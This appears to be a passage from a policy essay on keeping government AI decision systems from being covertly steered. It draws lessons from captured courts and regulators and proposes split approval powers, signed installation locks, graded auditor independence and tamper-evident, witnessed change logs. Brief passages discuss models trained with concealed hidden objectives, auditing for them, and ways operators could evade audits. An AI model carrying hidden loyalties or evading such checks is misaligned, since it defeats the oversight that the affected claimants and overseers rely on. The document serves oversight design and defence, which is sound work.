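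Federal regulations require immigration judges to use their own independent judgment, which provides a benchmark for capture that doesn't depend on anyone's view of immigration. The benchmark matters because the administration could reply that voters elected a president who promised deportations, and that "capture" is being misused here in the way Carpenter and Moss complain about. The evidence of intent includes government advertisements for "deportation judges" and a whistleblower's testimony to Congress that trainers threatened to remove military lawyers serving as temporary judges unless they denied almost every case. If that testimony is accurate, there is a strong case that the immigration courts have been captured.

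### What US law now allows

Congress used to let the president dismiss the heads of many agencies only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent, and that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. On the same day the Court upheld the restriction for governors of the Federal Reserve.

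The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, or whether judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court are protected from dismissal. The ruling may also affect the administrative law judges who hear claims inside agencies. The federal board that hears civil servants' employment disputes has separately ruled that the administration can dismiss immigration judges at will. The Supreme Court will soon consider whether some of the wider changes to asylum deny people due process, according to Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*.

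Oversight of a federal AI system therefore can't rely on job security for the people at the top. The Congressional Research Service lists some tools Congress still has, including requiring a minimum attendance or more than a simple majority for decisions. A president who can dismiss every member of an oversight body can still defeat these requirements by appointing loyal replacements, unless the Senate refuses to confirm them.

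### Discipline and performance targets

Disciplining judges can protect an earlier capture of the courts from scrutiny. In 2019 a Polish judge, Paweł Juszczyszyn, ordered parliament to reveal who had signed in support of the candidates for the new judicial council. The justice minister ended his posting to a higher court within days, and in February 2020 the disciplinary chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40%. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Poland had punished him partly to deter him from examining the new judges' status. By then the EU's top court had fined Poland €1 million a day over the disciplinary chamber, and Poland had abolished the chamber.

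Colleagues can use discipline as well. In May 2019 Ukraine's Constitutional Court dismissed its own president, Stanislav Shevchuk, by twelve votes, the minimum the law required. The European Court of Human Rights' *Shevchuk v. Ukraine* (2026) found that two of the judges who took part had also made the main accusations and started the proceedings. The ballot was secret, but if both voted to dismiss him, as seems likely, the motion would have failed without them. The Constitutional Court then ruled that no other court could review such a decision. The human rights judges found a breach of his right to an impartial tribunal, seven years after he lost his job. They did not find that Ukraine's government had arranged it. (Rules that separate investigators from judges come in the next section.)

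US immigration judges have faced pressure from case targets and warnings of discipline. In 2018 the Justice Department told them to complete 700 cases a year, or about three each working day, and it dropped the target in 2021. A judge can often reject an incomplete application faster than hear a full one, so such a target can favor rejection even if it states no preference for either side. More recently, a department memo warned that judges who show "bias or hostility" to a party, particularly the government's lawyers, could face discipline. The president of the judges' association, Holly D'Andrea, has raised concerns about judges being disciplined for following the law over policy, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Immigration judge says Trump administration’s firings and policies are ‘disheartening’*.

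*Bureaucrats in Robes* (2020) draws on interviews with twelve former immigration judges and three former supervisors to argue that immigration courts look like courts but increasingly work like a strict bureaucracy. Federal courts probably examine them less closely because they look like courts. An officer's signature on an AI system's draft could mislead an appeal tribunal in the same way if the officer's managers reward agreement with the software.

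### Budgets and staff

Open threats to a court's budget can fail because everyone sees them. In 2014 a Kansas law took away the state Supreme Court's power to choose the chief judges of lower courts. The next year the legislature passed a budget that would end funding for the whole court system if a court struck down that law. The Supreme Court struck it down anyway in December 2015, and the legislature repealed the funding provision within weeks.

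Leaving a court short of staff attracts less attention. NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026) found that the immigration courts had also lost over 400 legal assistants, attorney advisers and other support staff, and that two courts had no judges. The San Francisco court, which once had 21 judges, has closed. The government has since hired many new judges, but the Associated Press's *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes packed courtrooms and shorter notice of hearings. Satterthwaite reports that nearly 50,000 people were scheduled for mass hearings in May 2026, up from about 37,300 in January. In these hearings, one judge may see 60 to 100 people in half a day.

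The government says it is clearing a backlog that built up over decades, and a backlog does harm people with good claims. But speed hurts whichever side needs time, which in these courts is usually the immigrant, who has to find a lawyer and collect evidence. (In a benefits appeal, delay would hurt the claimant more.) One way to speed up cases was through the scheduling software, which in some courts blocked staff from booking a hearing more than six months ahead. This limited judges' power to grant more time, even though the law on adjournments had not changed.

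### Dependence on the industry

The Minerals Management Service collected money from offshore drilling companies and also policed their safety. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the staff in one of the agency's royalty programmes had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. A second inquiry, published in 2010, found that an inspector in Louisiana had examined four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company, and had reported no violations. An informant also claimed that inspectors let companies fill in the inspection forms themselves, but investigators checked 556 files and could not confirm this.

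By the time that report appeared, the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing a vast oil spill. One columnist whom Carpenter and Moss quote called the agency a "rubber stamp" for BP, which was drilling the well. The agency's rules are better evidence of this than the gifts, which don't prove it alone. Many of the rules incorporated standards written by the industry's association. The MMS had considered compulsory safety management plans in 1991, but the industry preferred a voluntary scheme, and the plans became compulsory only after the explosion. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of weakening corrosive capture.

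Even this case may not have been capture. Christopher Carrigan's chapter in the same book argues that Congress and successive presidents had wanted more drilling and more revenue, and that the agency gave them what they asked for. The agency also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. After the spill, the government abolished the MMS and split leasing, safety and revenue collection among three offices.

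The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended on Boeing for expertise. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of its safety work to a manufacturer's employees, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw around 1,500 people doing this work at Boeing. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. The safety analysis that Boeing sent to the FAA assumed that MCAS could move this part by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

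Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and brought all this to light. A congressional inquiry in 2020 obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did delegated work said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The FAA was partly a victim, but it was easy to deceive because it relied on Boeing for the facts. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work and forbids the company to interfere with them.

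The change to MCAS closely resembles a change to an AI decision system's threshold. The aircraft flew with a different number from the one the FAA's engineers had reviewed.

### The same levers in an AI system

| Lever over people | Counterpart in an AI system | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a sympathetic judge | Choosing a model that already leans the desired way | One judge hears a share of the cases, while one model decides all 1,000 appeals a week. An auditor can try the model on sample cases first. |
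| Removing a judge | Replacing the model or rewriting its system prompt | A dismissed judge can sue or talk to a journalist. A replaced model can't, but the operator can restore it exactly if somebody kept a copy. |
| Frightening the judges who remain | Pressing the officers who sign the drafts | The model has no job to lose, so a threat to replace it changes nothing until someone edits or replaces it. |
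| Discipline and targets | Retraining the model on decisions that managers liked, or adjusting it until officers override it less | A judge knows about the pressure and can complain. After retraining, perhaps only the engineers know. |
| Cutting budget and staff | Allowing less computing per case, a smaller library or fewer human reviewers | A starved court falls visibly behind. A starved AI system can still issue every decision on time. |
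| Dependence on the industry | Relying on the vendor for the model, its updates and its test results | Boeing needed the FAA's certificate before it could sell the aircraft. A vendor may need nobody's approval to update a model already in use. |

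## Dividing the authority to change the system

An operator can secretly steer an AI decision system if the same people control every step of a change to it, or can give orders to those who do. The remedy is to separate authority so that no one person or chain of command can propose, approve, install and audit the same change.

### Listing the parts and sharing out the powers

The agency first lists every part that can alter a decision, because nobody will review changes to a part that isn't on the list. xAI published Grok's prompt in 2025, but the old instructions behind the July incident came in through other code. The benefits agency's list has seven entries:

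- the routing rules that sort appeals into queues
- the library of statutes, guidance and past decisions, and the rules for ranking them
- the system prompt
- the model, including its filters and any further training
- the threshold and the list of permitted outputs
- the officers' screen, their targets, and the rules on when they must give written reasons
- the permissions to edit any of these, and the settings of the change log

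The last entry needs the most care because an engineer who can grant editing rights or switch off the log can acquire every other power.

The agency then gives each power to a different body.

| Power | Who holds it | Who appoints or pays them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The policy unit, or the manager responsible for the part | The minister | Must state the reason and the expected effect on grants. Has no editing rights. |
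| Propose a model update | The vendor | Its owners, and the agency under contract | Delivers a copy for testing. Has no access to the running system. |
| Approve | A standards board of three people with fixed terms | A judicial appointments body chooses them and parliament sets their budget | Can't draft changes or decide cases. |
| Install | The government's shared IT service | The finance ministry | Can install only what the board has signed. |
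| Audit | The legislature's audit office | Parliament | Can read everything and change nothing. |
| Reverse | The president of the tribunal that hears further appeals | The judiciary | Can only restore the last approved version. |
| Make an emergency change | The IT service's duty engineer, with one board member | As for the IT service and the board | Expires after three working days unless the full board ratifies it. |

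The board checks only for the three marks of lawful policy: authority, disclosure and generality, not whether the policy is wise. If the minister publishes a lawful order raising the standard of proof, the board must sign the new threshold of 65, however harsh its members think it. It refuses to sign if the minister won't publish the order. This limit largely answers the objection that unelected officials could block an elected government. A hostile board could still stall by raising repeated queries, so it needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and should have to publish its reasons for any refusal.

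The vendor is the hardest party to fit into this division of authority. Many agencies use a model that runs on the vendor's own computers, where the vendor can replace it overnight. The contract must then specify the exact version to be used and require notice of any update. Some vendors will refuse, or charge a lot to keep an old version running, and delaying updates also delays useful repairs. An agency that accepts automatic updates has given the vendor the power to propose, approve and install changes.

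### Making the rule hard to bypass

A written rule that staff must get approval is not enough, because somebody can ignore it, as an xAI employee did in May 2025. The installation software itself should block any change without the right signatures. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, describes a prototype of such a lock, designed for AI agents that take risky actions such as releasing new software. It works in four steps:

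1. The agent registers a request and receives a random reference number.
2. Separate authorities each check one condition and sign a statement that carries the number and an expiry time. One might confirm that the software passed its tests, another that two reviewers approved it, and a third that a scan found no serious security holes.
3. The lock checks each signature against a list of known signers. It stops the request if a statement is missing, out of date or tied to a different request.
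4. The lock applies a fixed rule to the signed facts, and blocks the action unless the rule allows it.

The same lock would work for human staff. At the benefits agency, the board's signature should also cover a code computed from the exact wording of the change, so that a manager can't get approval for one sentence and install another.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the lock can confirm who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true, and that someone could split a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate. ICE's 2014 scoring edits show how that could happen, since it took two of them to rule out a recommendation of release for drug possession. The board should therefore review each proposal alongside the past year's other changes. The list of known signers also needs protection, since anyone who can add a name to it can approve anything. It belongs with the permissions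 in the last entry of the agency's inventory.

### Emergency changes

Some repairs can't wait ten days. Suppose the software starts copying one claimant's medical details into another's letter. The duty engineer can stop the system at any time and pass the appeals to human officers. But the officers couldn't keep up with 1,000 appeals a week for long, so the agency also needs a quick way to install a repair.

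The engineer writes the repair and explains why it is urgent, and one board member must approve it. The lock should choose that member at random when the request arrives, since a published rota would let a manager wait for a friendly member's week. The audit office receives a copy at once. If the full board has not ratified the repair after three working days, the lock removes it, and the system stays off until the board approves a version. The agency may not renew a change that the board has failed to ratify, or it could keep the change in place indefinitely.

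Even a window of three working days leaves some room for abuse, because the agency decides about 600 appeals in that time. If a manager used the emergency route to raise the threshold from 60 to 65, about 24 people would lose benefits they should have had, or about 288 a year if the manager did this every month. The agency should therefore have to reconsider every appeal it refused under a change that the board did not ratify. It should also publish how often it uses the emergency route.

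### Where the rules come from

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, brought separation of duty into computer security. They argued that military security is mainly about keeping secrets, while a business needs above all to stop people falsifying its records. Under separation of duty, one employee authorises an order for goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so a thief who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived needs accomplices. Their most basic rule for software was that anyone who can create or certify a procedure may not run it on live data. They also suggested assigning people to tasks at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

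The same person can hold different roles at different times. A clerk may both prepare vouchers and issue cheques, provided that they never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. An IT service with only a few engineers could work this way, with each engineer installing only changes that somebody else wrote.

The US standards agency, NIST, adopted these ideas in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that federal agencies use to secure their computers. One control requires an organisation to identify duties that need separating and to set access permissions accordingly. The people who manage access should not also manage the audit. Another control requires the organisation to review, document and monitor changes to a system's configuration. Optional additions block a change until it has the required approvals, or halt part of the system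 after an unauthorised change. A further option requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change, and NIST advises rotating this duty to make collusion harder. NIST says its August 2025 update left all of these controls unchanged.

These controls separate individuals or roles, and each organisation decides which duties and changes they cover. An agency could satisfy the two-person requirement with two engineers who sit in the same office and report to the same manager. The catalogue is meant to protect an organisation from dishonest staff, and it helps much less when the organisation's leaders are covertly steering the system.

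The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases. In formal hearings, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or a related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official also may not supervise the administrative law judge who hears the case. Agencies must assign these judges to cases in rotation as far as practicable, which makes it harder to pick a sympathetic judge.

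But the Act exempts the heads of the agency, who may approve an investigation and later rule on the result. It also doesn't protect everyone below them. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court held that Congress had left deportation hearings outside these rules, so the immigration judges whom the Justice Department has been dismissing never had this protection.

### Why two approvers under one superior add little

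Suppose two people must approve each change, and each would let a covert steering attempt through with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, an attempt gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose that both approvers report to the same director, that there is a 0.05 probability that the director orders them to approve the change, and that they obey if ordered. The other 95% of the time, they fail independently as before. The probability that the change gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 60 attempts in 1,000. The shared superior makes the change about six times as likely to get through, even though the agency still has two approvers with different titles.

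Adding approvers under the same director won't fix this. Even with ten, the probability that they all fail is still just over 0.05, because one order reaches all of them. Moving a single approver out of the director's reach helps far more. With one approver under the director and one outside, the first fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 and the second with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.0145. This is less than a third of the probability for any number of approvers who are all under the director.

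These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often directors order such changes. If they did so only once in 1,000 attempts, it would hardly matter that both approvers shared a director, and an agency worried mainly about rogue engineers could reasonably keep both in-house. But in the ICE case the change came from headquarters, and in Poland the justice minister replaced the heads of courts. Where the leadership is the most likely source of steering, 0.05 is probably too low an estimate for the director.

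The benefits agency's table has a weakness of this kind. The policy unit answers to one minister and the IT service to another, and a prime minister can direct both. The arrangement depends on the board and the audit office, which is why neither answers to the government.

### Who could hold the independent roles

Courts that use AI could run the system themselves. Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, makes the case for this in her speech *Without Fear or Favour* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). She warns of "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few commercial systems "updated invisibly and controlled externally". She expects courts to gradually standardise their prompts, then their summaries and risk scores, and eventually their outcomes. Even if nobody acts improperly, a model that the government buys may reflect the government's priorities,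 and a model built for speed and settlement may undervalue a public hearing.

Sharp doesn't describe a case in which this has happened or propose a particular body to run the technology. She thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI to help the Crown Court, which had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than double the 2019 figure. The shortage of money that contributed to this backlog also makes it hard for courts to build their own systems. The justice ministry's funding for the courts service was 21% lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11. A court that can't afford its own platform will probably take whatever the ministry buys.

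*AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas, 2026) makes the fuller case for judicial control. Popotas, a former official of the EU's top court, wants judicial authorities to choose and test one official system instead of letting each judge pick a tool. The courts should own their data and have a contractual right to audit the vendor's algorithms. Popotas recognises that this would take a large investment and specialist staff, and argues that these technicians need as much protection from pressure as judges. That is a good point, because a minister who can dismiss the person maintaining the prompt can influence rulings without dismissing a judge. But he lists ministries of justice among the bodies that should control courtroom AI and later insists that the executive must not control it, and only the second position is compatible with separated authority.

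A court-run platform suits the benefits agency less well. If the tribunal ran the agency's software, its judges would hear appeals against decisions from a system they had approved. The Administrative Procedure Act separates investigating from judging to avoid that kind of conflict.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office or as a new body. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use for hidden objectives, meaning goals that someone has trained into a model and concealed. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

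Executive agencies have strong reasons to look for a model that secretly favours its maker or a foreign power, but little reason to look for one that favours the president. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts, export licences for chips and decisions on antitrust cases, so a company might build in what it thinks officials want without being asked. The Foundation for American Innovation offers no evidence that this has happened, but its point about who would look for it is sound. An evaluator would also need extensive access to the model. In an experiment the article cites, auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's internal numbers and its training data.

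GAO has decades of practice in auditing agencies, and only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. GAO would still need to hire specialists who can earn far more at AI companies. Congress could let GAO audit an agency's changes but not approve or block them, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. When the president's party controls Congress, there may be nobody willing to act on GAO's reports. Congress can also cut GAO's funding.

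Private certifiers are the quickest to set up and can spread the cost of expertise over many customers, but the operator usually chooses and pays them. A certifier that fails too many systems will lose business to a more lenient one. The FAA's dependence on Boeing's employees shows how badly a company can police itself. A regulator could reduce the pressure to pass systems by collecting a fee from every operator and assigning certifiers at random.

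For the benefits agency, the best arrangement is probably to have a legislative audit office hire certifiers for technical tests and a separate board approve changes. Someone could still capture either body over time, as governments have captured courts. But different institutions appoint them, so a government would have to control both. The auditor can also report a board that has started to approve everything.

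### Grading an auditor's independence

Official guidance often treats independence as a yes-or-no question. A British government toolkit of September 2026, for example, recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't say how independent they must be. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

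| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technical basis of the audit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own system | The same model, version, instructions and tools | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | A different version of the model, with shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the operator or vendor could rewrite |
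| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | Another vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and key checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that proves which software produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the same model as the operator and relies on the system's own account, the auditor scores 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. If a vendor won't disclose what its model consists of, the technical grade can't exceed 1.

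The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the system's parts, maps who pays and instructs whom, compares the technology on both sides, grades each important record, and tests the system. A named person then signs the opinion, since the protocol doesn't let an AI system issue one, and the auditor publishes the three grades with it. Each important record must also specify what it covers, because an authentic log may still leave out half the cases.

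The technical grade matters because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the shared-superior calculation to technology, replacing the director's order with a common flaw. They cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes. So adding a second vendor's model helps less than it seems to, and simple rule-based checks or human reviewers are better for the most important points.

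One study calculated how various audits would perform on an imaginary purchasing system. An internal team using the same model family and ordinary logs would find and report 5.9% of the faults in two of four categories and none in the other two. An outside firm using the same model family and better records would reach 8.9% in its worst category. An internal team with different technology and the best records would reach 51.6%, which suggests that technology matters more than who employs the auditor.

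That conclusion does not carry over from accidental faults to covert steering. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed their inputs rather than measuring them, including that an internal team would report 60% of the faults it found. If the team's own director ordered the steering, the true figure could be close to zero. Below about 10%, the outside firm would do better even with the operator's own model.

The benefits agency's audit office would score 3 for control, because parliament appoints and funds it and the law gives it access. It could score 3 for technology if people read the changes and it used simple statistical programs. But if it had to rely on logs that the agency's IT staff could rewrite, it would score only 1 for evidence, and therefore 1 overall. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation, an auditor with these grades found none of the cases in which an operator had rewritten the log.

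## Keeping a change log that the operator cannot rewrite

The benefits agency's audit office needs a record of changes that the agency's IT staff can't secretly rewrite. The agency can't prevent edits on its own computers, but it can keep a tamper-evident log that lets outsiders detect any later deletion or alteration.

### What each entry must hold

Suppose the minister publishes the order raising the standard of proof, and the standards board signs the new threshold of 65. The log entry might read as follows, where a "hash" is a short code that a computer calculates from the exact contents of a file.

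| Field | Entry for this change |
|---|---|
| Part changed | Threshold, from 60 to 65 |
| Hashes | One for each of the seven parts on the agency's list, including the six that did not change |
| Vendor's version | The exact dated release of the model |
| Proposed by | Head of the policy unit, with signature |
| Approved by | The board members, with signatures |
| Reason | The minister's order, with its number and date of publication |
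| Test results | On 2,000 past appeals, grants fell from 1,000 to 920 |
| In effect | From 9:00 on 16 March, until a later entry replaces it |

The agency then calculates an eighth hash from the first seven and uses it as the version's identifier. If anyone changes any part, the identifier changes too, even if the stated reason for the change doesn't mention that part.

Many records cover the model and little else. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies publish about changes to models they already sell. Eight kept release notes, but these covered launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour, and only two companies flagged changes that mattered for safety. The paper proposes that any change to a prompt, filter, document search or routing rule be logged and disclosed within a fixed time, even if it has no measured effect. That would suit the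 benefits agency, because the line about back injuries barely changed the total number of grants.

The agency is most likely to forget to log changes to its library and its routing rules. Staff may add guidance notes every week without thinking of this as a software change, and an IT contractor may treat changes to the queues as office administration.

Updates on the vendor's side are harder to record because a product name doesn't identify a version. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept one model name for nineteen months while it changed the model behind it across ten releases. Only two of the nine companies published which dated version each general name stood for. The hosting company also matters, since Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own service does not apply the same filter.

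A vendor can commit to one model without revealing it by publishing a hash of the model, as providers do in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model it runs by a hash and keeps old versions available. *Atlas* (2025) extends the idea to a model's whole life by logging known good hashes, which would expose a file swapped between stages. The agency's contract should require at least the vendor's hash, since otherwise the log holds only a name, which the vendor could reuse for a different model.

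### Hashes and chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing "full" to "limited" in the system prompt gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

A hash alone doesn't protect the log, because staff who replace a file can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

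h(t) = H(entry t, h(t − 1))

In a hash chain, each log entry's hash depends on the one before it, so altering an entry changes its hash and every hash after it. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies this method to models that keep adapting in use. Each version of the model's internal numbers becomes an entry in the chain, so a company can't secretly rewrite the history of how its model changed.

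The IT staff could still alter entry 40 and recalculate every later hash in a moment. The change would go undetected unless someone outside had kept a later hash from the original chain, so the audit office should save the latest one every evening. Some recent papers on AI systems acknowledge this dependence. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that logs the tools a language model may use, but its guarantee holds only if the operator exports the hashes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a log of AI policy decisions as local evidence only, because the log has no outside witnesses.

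A chain is also slow to check, because verifying an old entry means recalculating every entry after it. That hardly matters for a few hundred changes a year, but the agency should log its decisions too. At 52,000 decisions a year, the log would have more than a million entries after twenty years.

### A tree of four entries

A Merkle tree makes checking much faster. The computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules for the logs that protect web certificates.

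Real hashes are too long to work out on paper, so this example uses a toy rule that joins two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the log's four entries have the hashes 12, 47, 83 and 29.

```
          59
        /    \
      65      52
     /  \    /  \
   12   47  83   29
```

- Joining 12 and 47 gives 36 + 329 = 365, so 65.
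- Joining 83 and 29 gives 249 + 203 = 452, so 52.
- Joining 65 and 52 gives 195 + 364 = 559, so the root is 59.

A lawyer who has a copy of the third entry and the published root wants proof that the entry is in the log. The agency sends only two numbers, 29 and 65. The lawyer hashes the entry to get 83, joins 83 with 29 to get 52, and joins 65 with 52 to get 59, which matches the root. If the agency had given the lawyer a doctored entry with the hash 84, the same steps would have given 55 and then 80, which doesn't match the root.

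The audit office needs to know that the agency has only added entries to the log. It saved the root when the log had three entries. The third entry had no partner then, so joining 65 with 83 gave the root, 76. The agency now sends the numbers 65, 83 and 29. The audit office recalculates the old root, 76, from the first two and the new root, 59, from all three. The first three entries must therefore be the same in both versions of the log. If the agency had rewritten the second entry and its hash had become 48, the left-hand pair would give 72 instead of 65, and the old root would be 97 instead of 76.

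The toy rule has only a hundred possible values, so a cheat could easily find another entry that fits it. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, which makes such a search hopeless.

Proving that a log of a million entries includes a particular entry takes about 20 hashes (640 bytes), because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Proving that the log has only grown takes at most 21 hashes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to a proof.

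### What public logs have caught

Web browsers rely on certificates, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for a website's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that it was submitted to at least two logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. Laurie and colleagues point out that the logs let the people affected by a bad certificate find out about it, but don't stop it from being issued.

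*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that in September 2015 Google found a preliminary certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. An authority owned by Symantec, a security company, had issued it. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more after a few minutes with the logs. A second Symantec audit found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, or Chrome might warn users away from sites using unlogged ones.

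In a more recent case that went worse, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells customers a service that watches them, but it admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it missed the certificates for more than eighteen months. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it received too many notices to review by hand. After outsiders noticed the certificates, staff misjudged the first two reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

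The benefits agency needs a rule that makes logging compulsory and somebody to read the log. The installation lock can enforce the rule by blocking each change until it receives proof that the change has been logged, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. Fina had logged its certificates even though most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 would have accepted them unlogged, and Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. To help people follow the log, the agency can offer alerts by subject. A legal charity that represents people with back injuries could ask to hear about every change to the prompt or the library. With a few changes a week, the charity would face far less noise than Cloudflare did.

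### Witnesses against a double log

An operator could still keep two logs. The agency might show the installation lock a log that contains an unlawful change and show the audit office one that omits it. Each log would have a valid root, and every proof within it would work. Engineers call this a split view, and Laurie and colleagues concede that their system doesn't prevent it.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed that independent witnesses sign each new root, and added such signatures to Google's certificate log software. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and won't sign a new one until the operator proves that the log has only grown since then. Readers reject any root that lacks enough signatures.

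The number of witness signatures a log requires affects whether its operator can maintain two versions of it. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small public directory of encryption keys whose log needs signatures from two of three witnesses. Two versions would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If three signatures out of ten were enough, two separate groups of honest witnesses could each sign a different version without noticing. Valsorda notes that anyone monitoring such a log would have to see signatures from at least eight of the ten.

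The agency could require signatures from four of five witnesses, perhaps the tribunal, a university, the bar association, a legal charity and another country's audit office. Five government departments would be a poor choice because they share a superior. Keeping two conflicting logs would take eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. But the agency couldn't install any change while two witnesses were offline.

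An operator can also hide recent changes by showing people an old root with genuine signatures. Each witness should therefore date its signature, and the agency should publish a newly signed root every day, even if nothing has changed.

None of this requires much engineering. Valsorda added the log, the witnesses and the privacy protections to the directory with fewer than 500 lines of code, and the witnesses delay each new root by less than a second. The shared public network of witnesses is less mature. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, volunteers host 15 small witness devices, but one team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for them all. Witnesses also don't read the entries, so they would sign a log of false entries as long as nobody had altered it.

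### An identifier on every decision letter

Even a perfect log is useless to the warehouse worker if she can't tell which entry applies to her, so her refusal letter should carry the identifier of the version used to decide her case. Her lawyer can then look it up, find that the threshold rose from 60 to 65 two weeks before the decision, and read the minister's order. The lawyer can ask for proof that the entry is in the log, but must also check that no later entry had replaced it by the date of the decision, because proof of inclusion doesn't show that.

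An identifier for the whole system doesn't show which queue her appeal went to or which guidance the search found. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes a "route receipt" for each answer an AI system gives. It records the model requested, the model that answered, any switch to a backup, the tools used and references to the documents retrieved. If the operator withholds a detail, the receipt must record the omission and the reason for it. In Schmalbach's invented example, a legal software company tests a model version dated 2 March, but its customers get answers from a version dated 18 April under the same name. The newer version leaves an exception out of a contract summary. Without the receipt, the engineers would have had to guess among half a dozen causes.

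In April 2026, Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs. Most disclosed some of these facts, but none supplied a full record that a customer could keep with the answer. The benefits agency would have to assemble its own record and should add the score and the queue to it.

If every decision has a receipt, auditors can count the cases each version decided. A version that ran for ten minutes and decided one appeal deserves immediate review, since a favour for a named party could produce that pattern. Claimants can also compare letters. If two people with the same injury found the same version identifier but different queues on their letters, they would have good reason to ask how the queues differ.

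### Secret and personal content

The agency has legitimate reasons to withhold some text, because a rule for spotting forged medical reports would be useless if forgers could read it. In such cases, it can publish the hash at once and the text later, and anyone can then check that the two match. According to a copy of its 2024 announcement on ComputerBase, Apple similarly promised to publish the software for its cloud AI servers within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaced it.

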